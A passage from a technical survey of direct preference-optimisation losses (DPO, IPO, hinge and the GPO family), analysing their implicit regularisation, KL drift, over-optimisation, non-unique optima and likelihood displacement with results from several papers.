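Shared parameters can also narrow a gap. Xu and colleagues tracked 50 hard MATH examples and counted those whose gap rose above 100 nats and later fell back below. They counted 4 under standard DPO and 42 when they gave the rejected response's log-ratio three quarters of its usual weight.

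### The same gap with different entropies

A gap of 1,540 nats is too large to arise from tiny changes in the next-token distributions, though a gap of 14 could. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so a preferred response that starts at −139 nats, like the 200-token example earlier, can contribute at most 139 nats. At least 1,401 nats, most of the gap, would have to come from a fall in the rejected response's log-probability.

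Entropy depends on where the lost probability went, which the gap does not determine. In this example, a single position has a vocabulary of 42 tokens. The preferred and rejected tokens each start at a probability of 0.3, and the other 40 share the remaining 0.4 equally. All three outcomes below have a gap of 10 nats, so each loss has the same value for all of them.

| Distribution | Preferred token | Rejected token | Other 40 tokens | Token entropy (bits) |
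|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4, shared equally | 3.70 |
| Preferred token gains | 0.9 | 0.00004 | 0.1, shared equally | 1.00 |
| Many other tokens gain | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.9, shared equally | 5.26 |
| One other token gains | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.9, all on one token | 0.47 |

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their equation can't describe probability moving to other responses, because it allows only two. The gap is also a poor guide to quality, since its correlation with AIME accuracy was only about 0.13.

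## The three losses as one family, and their pull towards the reference model

DPO, IPO and the reference-normalised hinge all have the form f(βρ), where f is the logistic, squared or hinge function. Tang and colleagues named this family Generalized Preference Optimization and used it to study what keeps a model near its reference when the loss contains no KL divergence. Early in training, this pull towards the reference comes from the curvature of f at zero, and later it comes from the slope of f at large gaps. It acts on the responses in the preference dataset, whereas a KL penalty acts on responses the model generates.

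### One function of the gap

The loss functions come from binary classification. A rater's choice is the label, and βρ is the score that should have the right sign. Counting the pairs with the wrong sign gives a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Statisticians had already replaced the step with functions that fall gradually, and the preference losses reuse these. Tang and colleagues took three more from the same literature: the exponential loss of the AdaBoost algorithm, a truncated quadratic that stays at zero once it reaches it, and the Savage loss, which is less sensitive to outliers. They call the whole family convex, but the Savage loss is concave when βρ is below −0.69. The original ranking term of SLiC-HF is not in this family, because it depends on the reference model's lead as well as on ρ.

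They prove that, for any f, the model with the lowest possible loss is also the KL-regularised optimum for the reward that best fits the labels under the same f. As with DPO, the KL regularisation limits how far the model moves from the reference model only if something limits the reward.

### Widening and restraint near the start

A Taylor expansion around ρ = 0 separates two effects:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ²

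The slope f′(0) is negative for every loss in the family, so the second term falls as ρ grows, and training widens the gap. If f″(0) is positive, the last term grows with the square of the gap in either direction and limits this widening. The two effects balance at ρ = |f′(0)|/(f″(0)β).

For the logistic function, f′(0) is −1/2 and f″(0) is 1/4. For the squared function (βρ − 1)², they are −2 and 2, so the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. Completing the square shows that, near the start of training, a smooth loss at strength β behaves like the squared loss at β times this ratio. DPO at β thus resembles the squared loss at β/2, whose target is 2/β. At β = 0.1 the apparent target is 20 nats, equivalent to τ = 0.025 in IPO's original notation.

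DPO never stops at that target, but the quadratic approximation is a good guide to its weights until βρ reaches about 1. At β = 0.1 and gaps of 5, 10 and 20 nats, the approximation gives weights of 0.38, 0.25 and 0, while DPO's actual weights are 0.38, 0.27 and 0.12. The approximation is useless for the gaps of several hundred nats that Xu and colleagues measured.

The expansion fails for the hinge. The loss is a straight line, 1 − βρ, between a gap of zero and the margin at ρ = 1/β, so f″(0) is zero and the expansion contains only the term that widens the gap. It therefore predicts that the gap grows for ever. Only the corner at the margin limits the gap, and the derivatives at ρ = 0 are unaffected by that corner.

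### The slope at large gaps

The table shows the push on βρ, −f′(βρ), for all six functions. A positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it.

| Loss | Ratio at zero | Push at βρ = 0 | At 0.5 | At 2 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
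| Truncated quadratic | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Savage | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.025 | 0.00009 |

The push to widen the margin between the preferred and rejected responses fades but never ends under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. It stops under the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, and reverses under the squared loss. Tang and colleagues therefore expect the losses that stop or reverse the push to regularise more strongly at the same β, as they did in the three-action simulation where DPO ended on a single response. A developer would need a larger β to get the same regularisation from DPO.

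The exponential loss has the same ratio at zero as the squared loss, but at large gaps it behaves like DPO. The ratio at zero therefore doesn't determine how a loss behaves at large gaps.

### Stored responses and the model's own

The restraining term of the expansion is proportional to the squared penalty, which is the average of ½ρ² over the stored pairs. Like the KL divergence, this penalty is zero when the model equals its reference. The gradient of the KL divergence equals that of a squared penalty computed on different responses.

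The divergence depends on the model in two ways, through the log-ratio and through the responses over which it averages. Small changes in the log-ratio average out to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1. Only the second effect remains:

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π

Now take two responses, y_1 and y_2. The gradient of ½ρ² is ρ[∇log π(y_1) − ∇log π(y_2)]. Multiplied out, it has four products. If the model has just written both responses independently, the two products that mix y_1 with y_2 average to zero, and each of the other two averages to the KL gradient. Lowering the squared penalty on the model's own samples is therefore the same as lowering the KL divergence, at twice the strength. (Tang and colleagues state the identity without the factor of 2, which affects the strength of the penalty but not its direction.)

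The argument fails for stored responses, because the mixed products no longer cancel and the remaining products average over the wrong distribution. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) makes the same point about the squared log-ratio of a single response. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that the squared log-ratio's gradient is biased even when samples come from a slightly older version of the model, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that none of the KL penalties it compares has an unbiased gradient in that situation.

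The offline losses restrain changes only in answers that appear in the data, even if the model almost never gives those answers any more. Suppose a rejected answer's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.00000000002, a loss of 20 nats of log-probability, while the preferred answer's probability stays the same. The squared penalty for this pair is 200, but the rejected answer contributes almost nothing to the KL divergence because the model no longer writes it. Conversely, an answer outside the data whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5 adds 3.1 nats to the divergence and nothing to the squared penalty.

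Tang and Munos defend the squared penalty by noting that, on stored data, it is the only regulariser that leaves the optimal model unchanged. This helps only if the data cover the responses that matter and training gets close to the optimum. If the data don't cover those responses, a developer can add a KL term computed on fresh samples. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Importance of Online Data* and reduced the divergence of two Pythia models trained with DPO.

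### The mixture-of-Gaussians counterexample

Even when the squared penalty and the KL divergence share a minimum, lowering one may not lower the other. Tang and colleagues built an example in which each response is a single number. The reference distribution has three bell-shaped bumps, centred on −0.8, 0 and 0.8, with 30, 40 and 30 per cent of the probability. The model is the same curve shifted sideways by an amount c, the only trainable parameter. The stored data come from three narrower bumps at random positions. Both measures are zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty also has other local minima, some of them far from c = 0.

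The cause is visible in a version with stored data only around 0 and 0.8. The numbers are based on the widths Tang and colleagues used, 0.1 for the reference bumps and 0.05 for the data.

| Shift c | Squared penalty | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 9.6 |

At a shift of 0.8, the model's left bump lies over the reference's middle bump, and the model's middle bump lies over the reference's right bump. The two curves nearly agree at the stored data points, so the penalty is almost zero. The model's right bump, which holds 30 per cent of the model's probability, has moved to 1.6, where the reference has almost no probability and there are no data. Gradient descent starting from a shift of 0.6 would lower the penalty from 1.1 to 0.08 while raising the divergence by 2.8 nats.

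Preference training starts from c = 0, not from 0.6, and near 0 the two measures move together because all common divergences are close to quadratic for small changes. Tang and Munos saw a sign of this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. While the model stayed close to its reference, penalising the KL divergence or its reverse gave similar results. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one that started far from it, the choice between the two divergences mattered a great deal.

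### KL divergence and the squared penalty in summarisation

To test how far the agreement holds in a language model, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models to summarise texts, using a public data set of human preferences between summaries. (Their appendices give two different sizes for the model, 700 million and 110 million parameters.) They trained each model for 20,000 steps with the Adafactor optimiser and recorded the squared penalty on stored summaries and the KL divergence on summaries the model generated.

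With the squared loss and a large β, the penalty and the divergence rose together. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and soon became a poor indicator of the divergence. Where the two agreed better, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the divergence from about 0.3 to 32 nats. Tang and colleagues conclude that small changes in the penalty can cause much larger changes in the divergence. That is true in absolute terms, but in relative terms both grew by a factor of about 100.

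If measured on the model's own samples, the squared penalty would be about twice the KL divergence while both are small. Measured on the summaries in the data, it was about a tenth of the divergence, even at the low end of the range. This suggests that the models had changed much more on the summaries they wrote than on those in the data. The pattern was similar for all six losses, though the divergence varied slightly more under the logistic loss.

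### Win rates and the best value of β

Tang and colleagues used a second set of runs to compare quality. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled all the training pairs and later served as the judge, so the labels and the test used the same preferences by design. They trained the summarisers at nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 and at two learning rates, and tested them every 2,000 steps up to step 20,000. They compared each checkpoint with a model trained online against the same judge, and no checkpoint won more than about 15 per cent of comparisons.

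For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, a case of over-optimisation. The curves looked alike, peaking at similar heights and divergences. Each test used 256 prompts, so a win rate of 12 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, and the experiment could not have detected small differences between losses.

The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at a β of about 1, and the other losses at about 10. The Taylor argument predicts the direction of this difference, but for the logistic loss it predicts a factor of 2 rather than 10. The evidence for a factor of 10 is also weak, because the grid had only one value between 1 and 10, and elsewhere the paper reports a best β of about 1 for the logistic loss.

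Median divergence during training matched the losses' slopes at large gaps better than it matched their ratios at zero. At small β, the losses hardly differed. At large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses had the lowest divergence, the hinge came next, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses had the highest. Ranking the losses by their ratios at zero would have tied the exponential with the squared loss and given the hinge the highest divergence.

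In a third test, the summarisers were trained on the original human labels, and PaLM 2 compared 2,000 of their summaries with those of the SFT model. Nearly all the losses did best at β between 0.1 and 1, about a tenth of the best values under the other judge. The right β therefore depends on the labels and the evaluation as well as on the loss. When the losses were compared head to head at β = 0.1, all the win rates were between 46 and 53 per cent.

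Later work supports the similarity between DPO and IPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned β and the learning rate separately for each of eight losses. On summarisation with Llama 3.2 3B, DPO won 91.2 per cent of comparisons and IPO 91.4 per cent, with GPT-4o as the judge. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.0 per cent with DPO and 19.1 per cent with IPO. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-controlled win rate of the eight losses on AlpacaEval 2, whereas *SimPO* had reported IPO 3.3 points behind DPO after SFT of the same base model. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test a hinge loss, so the 2024 summarisation study remains the closest comparison of this kind for the hinge.

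In the summarisation runs, a larger β generally meant a smaller divergence. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that this relationship reverses when β is very small. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values the model hardly moved from its reference. The reversal occurs because a tiny β makes every update tiny, as it did in the solution for a single pair. Adaptive optimisers such as Adafactor hide most of this effect, which is probably why the 2024 runs did not show it at β = 0.01.

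Kruzhilov also observed runs with nearly identical DPO loss curves whose divergences differed several-fold. The loss depends only on the product βρ, so a gap of 10 nats at β = 0.1 gives the same loss as a gap of 100 nats at β = 0.01. This holds for every loss in the family, so a developer who compares loss curves across values of β learns little about how far each model has moved.

### Equal divergence, different entropy

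Tang and colleagues did not measure entropy, and their overlapping curves do not show that the losses spread probability equally. The KL divergence combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − E[log π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π

Here H(π) is the model's entropy in nats. The second part measures how improbable the new model's responses are under the reference model. A model can reach the same divergence by concentrating its distribution, or by producing more varied responses that are less likely under the reference model.

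Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an entropy of 0.72 bits. A model that raises the first token to 0.95 and one that lowers it to 0.61 both have a divergence of about 0.094 nats from the reference, but the model that raises it has an entropy of 0.29 bits and the one that lowers it has 0.96 bits. On a plot of quality against divergence, both models would have the same horizontal position.

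Divergence constrains entropy only when it is small, because a model that has barely moved can't have changed the spread of its token distribution by much. At the same large β, the squared loss should therefore leave entropy closer to its starting value than the logistic loss does. This advantage disappears when each loss uses its own best β, because the losses then peak at similar divergences. Those divergences are averages over whole summaries. A divergence of 32 nats over a 40-token summary is 0.8 nats per token, which is enough for large changes in entropy in either direction.

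Some researchers have given entropy its own coefficient, separate from the pull towards the reference model. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) does this so that a model can concentrate more closely on the best responses than the KL term allows. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) does the same, but to keep outputs varied when DPO would amplify the majority's preference.

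## Drift from the reference model and probability on unseen responses

DPO, IPO and the hinge losses depend only on the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. A model can therefore drift far from its reference and write worse answers while its loss keeps falling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured this over-optimisation for DPO, IPO and the reference-normalised hinge. The paper traced it to the fact that many different models fit the same preference pairs equally well.

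### Over-optimisation in Pythia models

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers first used SFT to train the models on summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained each size for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs, with each of the three losses at seven values of β. An epoch took about 720 steps, with 128 pairs per batch. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the data set.

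Win rates rose as the models' KL divergence from the reference model increased, then fell as it increased further. At small values of β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models were at their best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while the divergence kept rising. That was about 180 steps into training, and the learning rate had reached its full value only at step 150. Each run had just four intermediate checkpoints, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. Even so, a developer who chose a small β and trained for the usual single epoch would have ended up with a worse model than one who stopped early.

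Under the same settings, the smallest model reached much higher divergences and lower win rates than the larger ones, and it began to over-optimise almost at once. Because DPO tends to make answers longer, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was also trained with a length penalty, which changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the decline. Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and the hinge loss, followed a similar pattern.

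In the Pythia study, humans labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could reflect disagreement between the two. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removed that possibility by using one reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the summaries. It trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of data. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the variants tested still peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then declined.

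Rafailov and colleagues also fitted a formula from earlier work on reward models to the Pythia win rates:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the peak is at log d = a/b − 1. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't favour this equation over the quadratic in d.

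### Poor warning signs

A developer could not have used the training loss or the ranking accuracy to decide when to stop training. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the preferred response. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate under DPO and the hinge loss. IPO had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and there was no visible relationship among models of the same size.

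*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a reason for such results. A training step can lower the DPO loss by improving the ranking of two stored responses, and at the same time lower the win rate by moving probability to poor responses that are not in the data.

The loss is an equally poor guide to the distance from the reference model, because it depends only on βρ. In two of Kruzhilov's runs, at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, the validation losses differed by at most 0.005 from the end of the first epoch onward, but the KL divergence was 2.9 to 4.1 times as large at the smaller β. Halving β at the same βρ doubles the gap ρ, which should increase the KL divergence about fourfold, since the divergence grows roughly with the square of small changes in log-probability.

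A fall in the preferred response's probability is also an ambiguous sign. If the preferred responses resemble samples from the reference model, as they may after SFT on similar text, their average log-ratio is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is never positive, so some fall is unavoidable once the model moves away from the reference. In the Pythia runs, this loss of probability, called likelihood displacement, accompanied both an initial rise in win rate and a later drop.

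Preferred responses that lose probability early in DPO training seldom regain it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked preferred responses through four epochs of DPO. Of those that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21 per cent with SquaredPO, a loss that regularises a response more strongly as its probability falls.

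### Lower divergence under IPO

At equal β, IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO and the hinge loss, which behaved alike, and was less prone to over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues considered this consistent with the argument for IPO, that DPO's loss enforces the KL constraint poorly. The result seems to conflict with the summarisation study by Tang and colleagues, in which the curves of quality against divergence looked much the same for all the losses.

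The two findings are compatible, because DPO needs a larger β than IPO's squared loss for the same regularisation. IPO can therefore reach a lower divergence at the same β even if both losses lie on the same curve. To test whether IPO gives better results for a given divergence, one has to compare win rates at equal divergence or tune β separately for each loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β separately in 2025, DPO and IPO performed almost equally well on summarisation.

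This does not fully explain the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which had little or no over-optimisation with IPO. If the losses share one curve, an IPO run that drifts as far as a declining DPO run should decline too. Perhaps none of the IPO runs drifted far enough to reach the falling part of the curve. A shallow decline could also be hard to detect, since a win rate of 50 per cent on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points.

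Alternatively, the squared loss might cause less unproductive drift from the reference model in a large model, because pairs at their target contribute no gradient to the shared parameters. That would not explain why the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised under IPO as well. Training the largest model with IPO at even smaller values of β, until its divergence matched that of the declining DPO runs, would help to distinguish between these explanations. The later experiments by Nguyen and colleagues don't do so, because they compared DPO with variants of DPO.

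### Many models with the same loss

The earlier three-response example for DPO showed that both responses in a pair can lose probability by the same factor without changing ρ or any loss built on it. SLiC-HF's ranking term doesn't change either, because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Only SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term discourages the drop, by rewarding a high probability for the target text.

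*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, the preferred and rejected responses could both lose probability even as the gap between them widened.

With many pairs, the argument takes a few steps of linear algebra:

1. List every possible combination of prompt and response, and write the model's log-ratios as one long vector with an entry for each combination.
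2. For each preference pair, make a row with +1 in the column of the preferred response, −1 in the column of the rejected one, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this row by the vector gives the pair's gap ρ.
3. Stack the rows into a matrix. The loss depends on the model only through the matrix times the vector.
4. Any change to the vector that the matrix turns into zero leaves every gap, and therefore the loss, exactly as it was. These changes form the null space of the matrix.

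The Pythia data give a matrix with 92,000 rows, while a single prompt can have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. The matrix therefore has an enormous null space. It contains every change that shifts the log-probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same amount, and every change to a response that appears in no pair. Probabilities must still add up to 1, but unseen responses can become more likely as the compared ones become less likely. So if a loss has a minimum, it has infinitely many, and they differ in how much probability the model gives to unseen responses.

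Rafailov and colleagues present the shared change as the harder condition and use conflicting labels to meet it. But a single pair is enough, because the probabilities of both responses can fall by the same factor. Conflicting labels still matter for DPO, because without them its loss has no finite minimum.

Their example has three responses and two labels. One rater prefers y_1 to y_2, and another prefers y_2 to y_1. Nobody has compared y_3 with anything. If the reference model gives y_1 and y_2 equal probability, any trained model that also gives them equal, nonzero probability minimises the DPO loss. The paper lists (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as two models that minimise it. At exactly (0, 0, 1) the gap is undefined, because it contains the logarithm of 0/0, but some models arbitrarily close to that point do minimise the loss. The table assumes a uniform reference.

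| Probabilities of y_1, y_2 and y_3 | Gap ρ (nats) | KL from the reference (nats) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.02 |

All four models also minimise the IPO and hinge losses. The hinge loss has still more solutions, because its losses on the two opposing labels add up to 2 at every gap between −1/β and 1/β. Minimising it therefore does not even fix the relative probabilities of y_1 and y_2.

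The loss permits the last row of the table, but these two labels alone would not move the model there, because training starts in the first row, where the average gradient is zero. In a real network, updates for other prompts can move it there, and the loss on this pair would not counteract them.

### IPO without full coverage

In an appendix, Azar and colleagues proved that IPO's optimum is not unique when the data leave out responses that the reference model can produce. In their counterexample, the reference model is uniform over three responses, and the data compare only y_1 and y_2. Minimising the IPO loss then fixes the ratio of y_1's probability to y_2's at exp([w(y_1) − w(y_2)]/τ), where w is the win rate against the responses in the data. Every model with that ratio is a global minimum, whatever probability it gives to y_3.

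IPO's finite target limits how far two compared responses move apart, but it does not limit the drift of the whole distribution. Suppose τ = 1 and every rater prefers y_1 to y_2, so the two win rates are 3/4 and 1/4 and y_1 must be 1.65 times as probable as y_2. The optimum of the original objective, with its explicit KL penalty, also depends on the win rate of y_3. Nobody has measured that win rate, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal probability of y_3 is between 0.23 and 0.44. The IPO loss allows any probability for y_3 from 0 up to almost 1.

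In the small examples, the compared responses start with a large share of the total probability, which is misleading because a typical 200-token answer may start at 10⁻⁶⁰. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses and found that it declined steadily under DPO but stayed stable under a bounded variant of the loss. The paper infers that probability moved to responses outside the data. For long answers, however, practically all the probability is outside the pairs before training begins, and a fall from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁷⁰ adds nothing noticeable to it. More importantly, the model is free to redistribute that probability among answers nobody compared. At a single position, a token can lose a sizeable amount of probability, which other tokens at that position must then gain.

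### One preference in a tree of 27 sequences

Rafailov and colleagues built a miniature language model so that they could track the probability of every possible sequence. A small recurrent network chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, much as a language model chooses tokens, which gives 27 possible sequences. The choices form a tree, so the network's position in the tree identifies every choice it has made so far.

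They first trained the network to imitate three of the sequences, 000, 110 and 222, where each digit stands for an action. Preference training then used a single pair, in which 110 was preferred to 000. They ran DPO, IPO and the hinge loss at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the training data, with most of it going to a few of them. Both sequences in the training pair, including the preferred one, could lose much of their probability. The three values of β gave similar results. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but further runs with the same settings distributed the probability differently. This would be expected if the loss has many equally good solutions and chance decides between them.

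The experiment used a single preference pair, an extreme case chosen to exaggerate the shortage of data. Additional comparisons would constrain the shared parameters more. The experiment still shows that a preference loss can move probability to unseen sequences through ordinary gradient descent, starting from a model that already imitates the preferred answer. Neither IPO's finite target nor the hinge loss's flat region beyond the margin prevented this.

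### Controlling the drift after 2024

Nguyen and colleagues looked at why the pull towards the reference weakens as a model drifts. For small gaps, DPO and IPO contain a penalty proportional to ρ², which matches the KL divergence only on the model's own samples. If the stored responses come from the reference model instead, the gradient of ½ρ² is

2E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] + 2KL(π_ref ‖ π) E[∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π_ref

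where r(y) is the log-ratio of response y. A training step goes against this gradient, so the second term lowers the probability of responses like those in the data. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the penalty itself drives probability to unseen responses, and more strongly as the model drifts. That reads too much into one term. The sum of the two terms depends only on differences between log-ratios, so a fall shared by all the stored responses does not change the penalty. The penalty fails to reverse such a fall, which is a different fault from causing it.

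One experiment compared the gradients of the squared penalty and the KL divergence on a problem with four responses. At large β, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. As β became small, their agreement quickly disappeared and could turn negative, in which case a step that lowers the penalty raises the divergence.

Their remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each pair's loss by

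[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] × [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

up to a maximum value. These weights make stored responses stand in for samples from the current model, provided that the stored responses came from the reference. If both responses in a pair have lost 5 nats, the weight is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no further influence. In the summarisation runs at β = 0.01, the weighted version of DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and avoided the decline. At β = 0.1 it drifted further than the other methods and still had a higher win rate. The weights can't pull probability back from an unseen response, because no pair contains it. They stop the training that pushed probability there.

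Other researchers adjust β during training. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) propose ε-DPO, which chooses β separately for each pair. To estimate how the preferred response's lead over the rejected one would change at a slightly smaller or larger β, the method shifts the model's logits slightly away from the reference model's or towards them, respectively. If a smaller β would widen the lead and a larger one would narrow it, the method lowers β for that pair. In the opposite case, it raises β.

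With Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data, ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. ε-DPO also did better at equal divergence than TR-DPO, which moves the reference model towards the current one during training and so permits more drift. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4 per cent with ε-DPO and 40.3 per cent with DPO. ε-DPO judges each pair by its two stored responses, so it can perform better for a given amount of drift without controlling the probability of responses outside the data.

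How much drift is worth allowing also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a model in which the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

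Once the divergence K from the reference model exceeds about log M, where M is the amount of data, further drift brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

They tested the dependence on M with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons that a 70-billion-parameter reward model had labelled. For each prompt they selected the response with the highest predicted reward from up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and growth in proportion to M explained 57 per cent. This is much stronger evidence that returns diminish sharply than that the gain follows √log M rather than log M.

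Aouad and colleagues did not train any language model on preferences, and the rule may not carry over to offline losses. Choosing the best of 8,192 candidates corresponds to a divergence of about 8 nats, and their theoretical limit for 92,000 comparisons is at most about 12, but the weighted DPO runs settled near 30. A larger divergence could be worthwhile with real responses, because they share features that let a model learn about answers nobody compared. Part of the divergence in offline training may also come from giving probability to unseen responses that bring no gain in reward, whereas selection from the reference model's own samples favours responses that the reward model has scored.

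## Which tokens gain when both responses lose probability

Many different models minimise these losses equally well, so the losses alone don't determine which tokens gain when both responses in a pair lose probability. That depends on the training steps, and two papers from 2024 explain how. *Unintentional Unalignment* traces likelihood displacement to the model's vector representations of the two responses, which also indicate which tokens gain. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely token moves probability to the most likely one.

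### One prompt and one-token answers

*Unintentional Unalignment* studied a minimal case of preference training, in which each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement and each response was a single token such as "Yes" or "Never". After one epoch of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, the researchers trained the model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens for 100 steps at β = 0.1. They did this separately for ten prompts and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, leaving five to ten runs per row of the table.

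The third column gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps. The fourth gives the net change in its probability over the 100 steps. A dash means that token was not among the three biggest gainers in most runs. Variants such as "yes", or "Yes" with a leading space, are separate tokens.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Net change | Tokens that gained |
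|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | – | variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – | variants of "Yes" |
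| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

In every row, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.2 at some point, even though training used only one pair and there was no other data to interfere. But in four of the six rows the token ended more probable than it began, so the fall was either temporary or only partly reversed an earlier gain from training. The largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, was harmless. "Yes" gained 0.53 in the first five steps and was later replaced by "yes", with and without a leading space, which has the same meaning.

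The researchers call displacement catastrophic when the tokens that gain probability mean something quite different from the preferred response. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose in all eight runs, by an average of 0.40 over the first five steps. By step 25 the model had returned to the intended answer, and the largest gain was for "no" with a leading space, up by 0.90. A developer who checked only the end of a longer run would have missed the earlier shift towards "Yes", which would have remained if training had stopped at step 5.

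SFT does not cause displacement, because displacement also occurred in models trained without SFT. In Llama-3-8B without SFT, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to almost zero.

The researchers repeated the experiment with IPO at τ = 0.01. OLMo-1B's "No" again fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25. The other falls were smaller than with DPO: 0.15 for OLMo-1B's "Yes", 0.25 and 0.04 for Llama-3-8B, and at most 0.03 for Gemma-2B. These smaller falls can't be attributed to IPO, because its learning rate was a tenth of DPO's. Higher rates made training unstable. The experiment also doesn't test whether a finite target prevents displacement. At τ = 0.01 the target is 50 nats, so at a gap of 10 nats the gradient with respect to the gap is still 80 per cent of its initial size. Larger values of τ hardly changed the probabilities.

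### The geometry of token vectors

A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of two vectors. One is the hidden embedding h, which the network computes from the text so far. The other is the token's unembedding vector W_i, which the model stores for every entry in its vocabulary. Training on a pair of single tokens moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. This changes every other token's logit too:

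change in the logit of token i ∝ W_i · (W_w − W_l)

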